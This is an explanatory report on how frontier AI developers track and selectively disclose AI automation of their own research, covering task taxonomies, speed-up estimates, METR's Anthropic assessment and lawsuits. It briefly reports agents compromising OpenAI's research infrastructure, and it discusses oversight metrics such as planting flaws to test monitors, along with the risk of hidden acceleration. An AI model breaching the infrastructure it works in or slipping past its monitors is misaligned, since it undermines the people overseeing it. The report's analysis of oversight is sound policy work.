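# Private Tracking of AI Research Automation: Why Developers and Governments Withhold It, and How It Could Be Shared

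## What does it mean to track AI progress inside the research pipeline?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do part of the work of developing new ones. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, already use their own models for a large part of this work, mainly programming and running experiments. They also measure how much of it the models do and how well. Two government institutes, one British and one American, test these models from outside the companies. Company reports and official publications include some of the results but omit many, so regulators and the public have only a partial view of how AI research is being automated.

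The British body is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That name is consistent with the September order, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaces the term "artificial intelligence".

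### The research pipeline

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides the research pipeline, the sequence of work that produces an AI model, into four stages. First, researchers come up with ideas, for instance that a change in the training method will improve performance, and decide which to pursue. Next, they design an experiment, which mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. They then run it, sometimes across many machines, and during a large run they have to watch for signs of failure and step in. Finally, they analyse the results, which suggest the next idea.

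This breakdown comes from *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), for which Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work on behalf of the research group Epoch AI. Their answers also covered communication and studying other people's work. The stages do not follow a neat sequence. Someone testing a new model design can hit a bug, form a hypothesis about its cause and devise a smaller experiment to check it, completing a whole research cycle within one step of another.

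The stages also take different amounts of time. Six of the eight participants called planning and choosing hypotheses extremely important, but their descriptions suggest that this takes few dedicated hours. Engineering and debugging took most of the time. One participant expected to need about five rounds of debugging for a single fairly complex training method. Another kept a painstaking spreadsheet of training jobs, a task that people who work on small experiments barely mentioned. Eight interviews are a small sample, and their forecasts have held up less well than their descriptions of the work. Only two participants expected that within five years agents (AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) would implement experiments from a plain-language description. By November 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, agents were writing and running code,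 fixing research infrastructure and carrying out experiments.

### Why the pace matters

Automation in the AI industry differs from automation in a field like accounting because AI is both the product and a tool for building it. AI systems can help to build more capable successors, which then help to build the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. The AI Security Institute applies the term to full automation, with no human intervention needed, while others also apply it to the stages leading up to that point.

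It is unclear how fast the loop would go. Chan and colleagues point out that a developer could run many copies of an automated researcher in parallel, around the clock, as long as it had the computing power. They add that two things could slow progress, since experiments would need the same chips and organisations take time to adapt to new tools. Still, they think some speed-up is plausible. Even a moderate one would bring forward capabilities useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and would leave the people who test models and build safeguards less time for each generation. Safety research might not speed up to match, because progress in safety is harder to measure than progress in capability.

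Much of this happens out of public view through internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. Companies publish reports on their models, but *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) notes that these reports cover individual models at public release and leave out how a company organises its research and how much of that research it has passed to agents.

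### A task list for AI research

Judging how far automation has gone requires a list of tasks that could be automated. Economists who study other jobs usually use O\*NET, a US database of about 1,000 occupations and the tasks in each. The nearest entry to an AI researcher is O\*NET OnLine's *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, which has 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", and others concern budgets, network maintenance and meetings with vendors. None mentions experiments, datasets or training a model. These tasks are too broad for anyone to record that AI had taken over writing experiment code but not choosing experiments.

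Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published in June 2026, proposed a finer list for this one occupation. The list is a capability taxonomy, which organizes the tasks in the research pipeline so that one can record AI performance or use on them. The three compiled more than sixty tasks from the literature and their own brainstorming, and sorted them into six categories. The descriptions below follow OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which applied the taxonomy to logs from the company's own agents.

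| Category | Work it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where resources go |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployments, outside work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions |

Work in the "Run" category might start with a finished benchmark and the software around it, and it ends with a set of final results. Epoch AI splits the category into three parts. Monitoring runs means watching training and evaluation as they happen, to catch and fix problems as they emerge. Hardware operations means keeping large clusters of chips in good order, well used and quick to recover from faults. Inference reliability means maintaining the service through which users reach a finished model. Each part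 covers more specific tasks, and examples from Owen's interviews include checking logs for training progress, detecting faults in the cluster and resolving errors. Owen classed such monitoring as among the easier work to automate because it is repetitive, though it may require high reliability.

The rule for splitting was practical. If AI might plausibly take over two halves of a task at very different times, the halves became separate tasks. The three authors cut especially fine wherever the work calls for research "taste", as in the decision whether to scale up a promising training recipe, since people disagree most about how soon AI will manage it. They then rated how far current AI automates each task:

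| Rating | What AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Adds nothing | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Occasional look-ups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
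| 5, autonomous | The task from end to end | Little or nothing |

The step from 3 to 4 deserves the most attention, because the human goes from making decisions along the way to approving a result. Epoch AI based the ratings on its own judgement and calls them quite subjective. A harder problem is that the list describes how people do research. AI systems that can pass information to one another in other ways may never need to write a memo of key takeaways, so that task could disappear without anyone automating it. Epoch AI concedes that the list would miss progress made by routes unlike human research.

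### Ability, use, speed and oversight

A record of AI progress needs more than a list of tasks. For each task, it could include at least four measures: how well AI does on tests of the task, how much staff use AI for it, how much faster research goes as a result, and how well humans still oversee the work. Public debate often confuses these measures.

Tests are the easiest form of tracking to publish. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from about 60 researchers, covering ten areas of AI development. In each task, an agent starts from a working baseline and is scored by how much of the gap to the best possible result it closes. For example, if the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent reaches 74%, it has closed 71% of the gap to 100%. The strongest of 13 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average. This does not mean it is 29.7% as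 capable as a researcher, because the best possible result can be a perfect score, which human teams do not reach either. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the first and broadest stage of a model's training.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to solve a more open-ended problem: inventing a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gains. Such results soon become outdated as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

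Use differs from capability, because a model that excels on a benchmark may go unused if it fits badly into a team's codebase. A company can measure use by counting the code its agents write or the hours they run, or by rating each task on the 0 to 5 scale according to what happens in practice. These measures don't show whether the work was useful, since a heavily used model may produce a lot of code that nobody needed.

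Of the four, the effect on speed is the one that matters for the feedback loop, and it is the hardest to observe. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) defines full automation as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its rate of progress would fall by less than 25%, a threshold Cotra admits is arbitrary. This definition is rightly about the effect on speed, but no company will run the test, so everyone relies on proxies such as the number of experiments per researcher. OpenAI acknowledges that such figures are easy to collect and hard to interpret.

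Oversight of AI research can change independently of automation and progress. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics covering all three, and define oversight as the extent to which people understand the research process and exercise informed control over it. Automation might improve oversight, since agents leave far more complete logs than humans do, but it might also produce more code than reviewers can read. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring oversight directly by deliberately planting flaws in the agents' work and calculating the share that neither automated monitors nor human reviewers catch.

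### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Ninety of them go on tasks that AI makes ten times faster, such as writing code and fixing bugs. The other ten go on choosing the question and judging the results, and there nothing changes. The ninety days shrink to nine. The project now takes 19 days, or 0.19 of the original time, and research goes about 5.3 times as fast. In general, if a share *p* of the time becomes *s* times faster,

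speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*),

a formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

If AI speeds up 90 days of a 100-day project tenfold, the project takes 19 days, so the overall speed-up is only about fivefold. The ten days of work that AI doesn't speed up, once a tenth of the project, now make up more than half of it. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the project would still take ten days, so the overall speed-up could never exceed tenfold.

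Automation has also changed which further improvements save the most time. Before automation, halving the time spent on choosing and judging would have saved five days out of 100. Now it would save five days out of 19, leaving 14, which is slightly better than the 14.5 left by doubling the speed of the coding agents again.

The calculation assumes a fixed amount of work done one task at a time. In practice, researchers with faster tools run more experiments and then wait for chips. The calculation still gets the direction of the effect right. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Those tasks might be coming up with ideas and interpreting results, which are vital but quick, and which participants in the 2024 interviews thought would be automated last.

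Two companies could both announce a tenfold speed-up on 90% of their research work and still have different prospects for further automation. At one, the remaining tenth might be monitoring training runs, which better agents may soon take over. At the other, it might be choosing what to try next, which may be harder to automate.

In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the paper on an open model for mathematics and search, nine of the model's core contributors rated AI autonomy in 11 categories of their own work on a five-level scale. Two operational categories came out at level 4, the design of model architectures and of learning algorithms at level 2, and the other seven at level 3. Agents ran the experiments far more independently than they designed the model, a difference that is lost in the average rating of 3.

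A task-by-task record would also be valuable to a competitor, which could do almost nothing with an average. The competitor could see where agents repay the investment and copy how the company uses them without repeating the trial and error. It could also see where the company is stuck.

### What developers' own task lists look like

Little is public about the lists large developers use internally. *ZGCM-1* shows that a developer can publish one, though a developer that releases its model openly has less to protect. OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories in its published analysis, but it may also have its own. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports on the same 0 to 5 scale, but in aggregate. It reported that in August 2026 AI at least collaborated in over 90% of the work and led in 26%, up from under 1% in February.

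To produce such shares, somebody at Anthropic must have divided the work into units and rated them, so the company presumably holds more detailed data than the totals. That data could be a full task list, a staff survey or a sample of logged sessions. No public document shows that a developer keeps a complete taxonomy of its own and conceals it. The public record shows only that companies have detailed data on how their staff use AI and choose for themselves what to release. OpenAI has said that it will balance future openness against "the need to protect security and proprietary information".

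## What have developers disclosed about their own research automation?

In 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published figures on how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI mostly reported how much its staff use agents and how often the agents succeed. Google reported how much of its code AI writes and whether its models were improving faster than before. Anthropic released figures on staff productivity and later let an outside evaluator examine private data, only part of which the evaluator could describe.

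The headline results from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the three companies. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 is hours of agent runtime per hour of human work, and Anthropic's figure of 8 is growth in lines of code per engineer. Google found no significant change in the slope of a test score.

### Agent use at OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, that is 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday, spread across many agents running at once. The total includes subagents, which other agents launch to handle parts of a task. Before June, agents ran for less time in total than humans worked.

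Runtime is an odd measure of work because an agent that fails for six hours adds six times as much to the total as one that succeeds in an hour, and a new model that did the same tasks twice as fast would halve the total. The spending figures also measure what agents consume. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day and the 90th percentile more than $7,000, at the prices outside customers pay. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

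AI use at OpenAI has grown outside research as well. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in June 2026 as in November 2025. For the median employee in a legal role, the increase was 13-fold. Some of the researchers' increase may therefore reflect a company-wide rise in use.

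OpenAI's breakdown of agent tokens by Epoch AI's task categories is more informative. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Planning's share is small partly because the breakdown counts tokens. Deciding to abandon a line of research can take one sentence, while the code to pursue it can take hundreds of thousands of tokens, so planning would look small even if agents did all of it.

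OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a human. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group still involved at least one human intervention. The rates exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. This probably matters most for open-ended research, where it may take weeks to learn whether an agent was right.

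Two other observations come closer to measuring research speed. In August, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI's computing power had also grown. Researchers were also asking each other for help less often. Posts fell in one of the main internal support channels, attendance declined at several teams' troubleshooting sessions, and one team stopped holding them. This is modest evidence, but it is harder to inflate than a token count, since people presumably asked less because they were getting answers elsewhere.

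OpenAI did not use any of this to estimate how much faster its research goes, and it expects overall progress to lag behind these metrics. It supports legally requiring developers to track such progress publicly, but concerns about security and proprietary information may still limit its own future releases.

### Where the agents fail

OpenAI published a follow-up on 18 November, *The jagged frontier*, which added the cost of agents relative to human labour, how researchers divide their time, and their views on using AI. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Epoch AI's "Run" category covers both watching training and serving models, so a single rating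 for it would hide most of that difference. The heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

Use of agents kept climbing through the autumn, but the number of experiments did not keep up. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, read OpenAI's charts as showing that token use had risen by about 900% since July, to ten times its earlier level. Lines of code per contributor had also risen steeply, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. We would expect this from the bottleneck calculation if chip supply now limits how many experiments people can run. But researchers might also be running bigger experiments or choosing them better, and a simple count cannot separate these explanations.

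The length of task that AI agents can handle depends heavily on the reliability required. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length predicted from benchmark scores. For 1 September, the benchmarks implied 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That puts the internal figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's agents finish almost half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, but they reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

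Naam concludes that forecasts built on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam also considers the obvious objection that some of the tasks people give to agents are impossible. If one request in five were impossible, no agent could succeed more than 80% of the time at any task length, and the measured horizon would fall sharply however good the agent was. The success rate at each length is therefore safer evidence than a single horizon, and the 46% figure by itself suggests real limits.

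On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released a different kind of record. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss of its base models, which have had no training after pretraining. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

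Unlike hours or tokens, loss measures the models that the research produced, and METR has used the record to estimate a recent acceleration. But loss also falls when a company trains on more chips or better data, so the record can help measure the pace of progress but doesn't show how much of that progress AI caused.

### Google's steady index

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It also found that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

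The second finding rests on figures in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code, and the share of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet around 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions, which leaves about 12% that agents handled with little steering. High AI involvement is compatible with this much human guidance because AI can write nearly all of a change while a person redirects it several times.

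The evidence for the first finding includes the General Capability Index, Google's internal score for the overall ability of its models. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the index had been rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

A steady index does not rule out a recent speedup in research. METR (2026) noted in July that acceleration in capability scores is a lagging measure, visible only once the gains are in a finished model. If agents began to speed up Google's research during the summer, a model released in October might show little of it. METR added that attributing progress to AI also requires estimates of how much human researchers and computing power contributed.

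In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, named recursive self-improvement as one of the main reasons for the lab's recent gains. The News International links this to a faster launch schedule, with four Gemini 4 models launched between 13 October and 18 November. This appears to contradict the October report.

The conflict is smaller than it seems. The News International uses the term in its looser sense, for AI that helps scientists build its successors, and Google already acknowledges automation of that kind in its second finding. AI could also be a major factor in progress without speeding it up. If each improvement took twice as much work to find as the one before, a lab would have to keep doubling its labour to hold its pace, and agents might supply the extra. The index would then rise in a straight line, whereas without agents it would have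 flattened. Launch dates don't settle the matter either, since a company can release several versions of one generation in quick succession.

In October Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to computing power and investment, but in November its chief named AI's own help among the main causes of the lab's gains. The two statements may refer to different gains. To resolve the difference, Google would have to publish how much of the index's growth comes from chips, staff and AI. The News International reports no such estimate from Kavukcuoglu.

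### Anthropic's productivity figures

Anthropic has published the most flattering numbers of the three, with several caveats. According to its *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Engineers were merging eight times as much code as before, but the baseline is unclear because the introduction compares present output with 2021–2025 and the main text compares it with 2024. The two comparisons should give different results, since output had already begun to climb in 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

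Anthropic also polled 130 research staff in March. The median respondent estimated that the model Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked for basic survey details, such as the wording of the question and how long people spent answering. In May, METR (2026) similarly criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research.

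Direct tests are more convincing, but only for a narrow range of tasks. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. However, the task has a fixed goal, and the program can be checked and timed at every step. Current AI does best on this sort of problem.

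In a second, more open-ended test, Anthropic gave a team of agents an AI safety problem about whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

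To test judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated the model's suggestion better than the human's 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the human had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general, and the result is useful mainly for the increase it shows over five months.

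Anthropic also reports a 76% success rate for Claude on the most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. This figure isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic grouped its tasks by how open-ended they were and OpenAI by how long a human would need. Both companies had AI judge whether the tasks succeeded.

### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

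None of these figures measures the pace of progress. For that Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. In its standard form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how sharply the score rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the results together gives every model and every benchmark a place on one scale, even if no model has taken every test.

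The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few benchmarks link the internal scores to the public ones, so the two can't be compared directly. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means ability is rising twice as fast. The trend up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, equal to roughly five months of progress at that rate.

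In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It continued to rate the risk from automated research as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less confident in this rating than before, because models now score too close to the maximum on its best task-based tests for those tests to measure further improvement. Anthropic also had a stronger system, "Model 2", which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports it did not plan to release.

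The private version of the report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two.

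METR had much more access to a developer than any earlier outside reviewer whose findings are public. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

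Readers cannot check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, among other material. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety work.

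Even what outsiders can see depends on private models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) traces the published estimate from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report released with it) to about 1.7 in a later card and 1.9 in METR's report. The rise from about 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding internal models. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump on an otherwise unchanged trend.

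Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if the pace of AI progress has doubled, research labour must have sped up around ten times. Progress comes from larger training runs and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If training runs grow as before, doubling the total from two to four requires better methods to contribute three. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold increase in the contribution from better methods. Finding these methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments, and if the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour. Labour must then speed up by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to around ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve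 times.

The match is suggestive, but it compares a rough model with the kind of self-report that METR distrusts. Grendel1209 objects that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so a similar speed-up should be visible in OpenAI's data, but the number of experiments there has levelled off. This objection is somewhat persuasive, but it depends on both companies using agents in similar ways and on faster progress requiring more experiments per person.

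### Which figures could trigger action?

A developer's safety framework sets capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards. Of the three companies, only Anthropic has published a number that could nearly be used to check whether it has met its threshold for AI research. Under the policy that took effect in July 2026, as Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation could plausibly explain the increase. In the filing for its share sale, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's results as showing that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had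 in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

The 1.9 estimate is inconclusive, both because its interval is wide and because METR's baseline may be too high or too low. The baseline runs to October 2025, when Claude was already writing a good deal of Anthropic's code. If AI had sped up research during that period, the baseline is too high and the true ratio is above 1.9. But the policy calls for the *fastest* sustained rate before AI mattered, and some earlier period may have been faster than METR's average, which would lower the ratio.

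OpenAI's figures correspond much less closely to its thresholds. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy, set the "High" threshold at a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career research engineer would have helped in 2024. The "Critical" threshold was full automation, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Agent-workdays and tokens cannot show whether a model has reached either threshold, and OpenAI's count of experiments begins in January 2025, so it lacks a 2024 baseline. The loss record would be the best place to look for the speed-up described in the "Critical" threshold.

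In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. OpenAI had set this as a goal but had not tied any safeguards to reaching it. It had restricted its research that summer for other reasons. In July it temporarily shut down a service used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it confined work on its Astra model to more secure environments after seeing early evidence of critical cyber capabilities.

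Google's first finding uses almost the same wording as its threshold. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework set a level for models whose use had substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. The framework did not quantify "substantially," so an outsider could not say what slope of the General Capability Index would have led Google to the opposite finding.

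| Measure | Units | Baseline | What is missing | Does any value trigger action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agent use | Agent-workdays per human workday; dollars a day | Human working hours; none for spending | Useful output, effect on research speed | No |
| OpenAI: task success | Share of tasks, by time a human would need | January 2026 | Tasks with uncertain outcomes | No |
| OpenAI: pretraining loss | Prediction error on its own code | Earlier base models | AI's part, as against chips and data | Not directly |
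| Google: AI-written code | Share of code and of code changes | April 2026 | Difficulty of the changes, effect on research speed | No |
| Google: General Capability Index | Index score over time | Its own earlier trend | Separate contributions of chips, staff and AI | "Substantial" acceleration, with no number (2025 framework) |
| Anthropic: staff output | Lines of code; self-estimated multiples | 2024 or 2021–2025; work without AI | Survey wording, value of the extra code | No |
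| METR on Anthropic's capability index | Ratio of two slopes | March 2024 to October 2025 | Redacted evidence on causes and bottlenecks | Yes: a doubling plausibly due to AI |

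## Why would a developer keep these measurements private?

Developers have given only brief reasons for withholding data. OpenAI cites security and proprietary information, and Anthropic told METR that the evidence it redacted could help other developers. Outsiders have to infer the other motives from what happens to companies that publish. Companies also have good reasons to publish, and economists have a simple model of when those outweigh the reasons for secrecy.

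### What rivals could learn

Published usage figures could help rivals work out when a developer began using a new model internally. On 6 September, OpenAI published its first figures, including a chart of the median researcher's daily spending on agents. Spending had levelled off at about $150 to $165 going into July, then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. The programmer Simon Willison guessed that day that the climb began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra (Willison, 2026). The guess may be wrong, but a rival could test it against its own usage data, and might learn how long OpenAI had used its best model before anyone else could. The chart covered the whole research organisation, and a breakdown by task would also show what the new model was first good at.

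Knowing a rival's weaknesses is also useful, though perhaps less than it seems. OpenAI published its agents' 75% failure rate on complex inference coding, but other developers' agents may struggle with the same work, in which case OpenAI revealed little that would help them. Rivals would gain more from knowing which methods produced the gains and what now limits research. Anthropic redacted this kind of material from METR's assessment. Fear of helping rivals is therefore a good explanation for withholding causes and bottlenecks, but a weaker one for withholding totals.

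Chan and colleagues also mention individual privacy as a reason to share some metrics with only a few recipients, such as auditors. One of their metrics is how researchers divide their time. In a team of five, a breakdown of hours by task would come close to identifying individuals.

### What a high score sets off

Under a developer's own safety framework, a high score can trigger safeguards that slow its work. OpenAI's September report gives a rare estimate of this effect, although for hacking ability and not for research automation. In the week after OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments in August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI therefore lost little computing power overall, but the safeguards slowed work on its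 most capable model, where a delay presumably hurts the company most.

A company that sets a threshold and also measures its own distance from it has an obvious interest in finding that it is still below. The closest thing to evidence that this interest affects what companies publish is that Anthropic left out of the public version of its August risk report how close its private estimate was to two. The omission could reflect that motive or ordinary caution about an uncertain number, and Anthropic did show METR the more revealing version.

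High scores could also bring new laws. Congress has so far stopped short of regulating AI, but *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that this may change after the Democrats' victory in the November elections. Evidence that AI research was speeding up sharply would strengthen the case for regulation. In January, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) warned that an enormous acceleration could instead happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company.

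### Statements as evidence in court

Courts are a more immediate concern than Congress. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) and EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describe several attempts to restrict development by court order, and California filed its own suit on 16 November.

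| Plaintiff | Defendant | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|
| Florida (suit in June, motion in September) | OpenAI | No new models without outside oversight |
| Eight states (October) | OpenAI | Financial penalties; no self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values |
| Four nonprofits (12 November) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division | No models more capable than the companies' best at the time of filing; no AI that autonomously conducts or directs research into such models |
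| California (16 November) | OpenAI | An injunction, civil penalties and an end to the alleged public nuisance |

The nonprofits built much of their case from the defendants' own words. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes several of their statements in its first pages, including a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Another comes from the registration statement for Anthropic's share sale, which Anthropic amended on 10 November, two days before the complaint. In it, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. According to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, the statement devotes more than 90 pages to risks. Anthropic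 could hardly have left them out, since US securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose material risks. Such disclosure protects a company from its shareholders, but in this case it also gave material to people who want to shut the company's research down.

Measurements of research automation would be especially useful to these plaintiffs. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the complaint lists recursive self-improvement first among five practices it calls unlawful. If a court granted the order against AI that autonomously conducts or directs research, a task-by-task record would be the natural evidence of a breach, and much stronger evidence than a company-wide average. A developer that had rated its AI 5, "autonomous", for choosing what to investigate would come close to admitting the breach.

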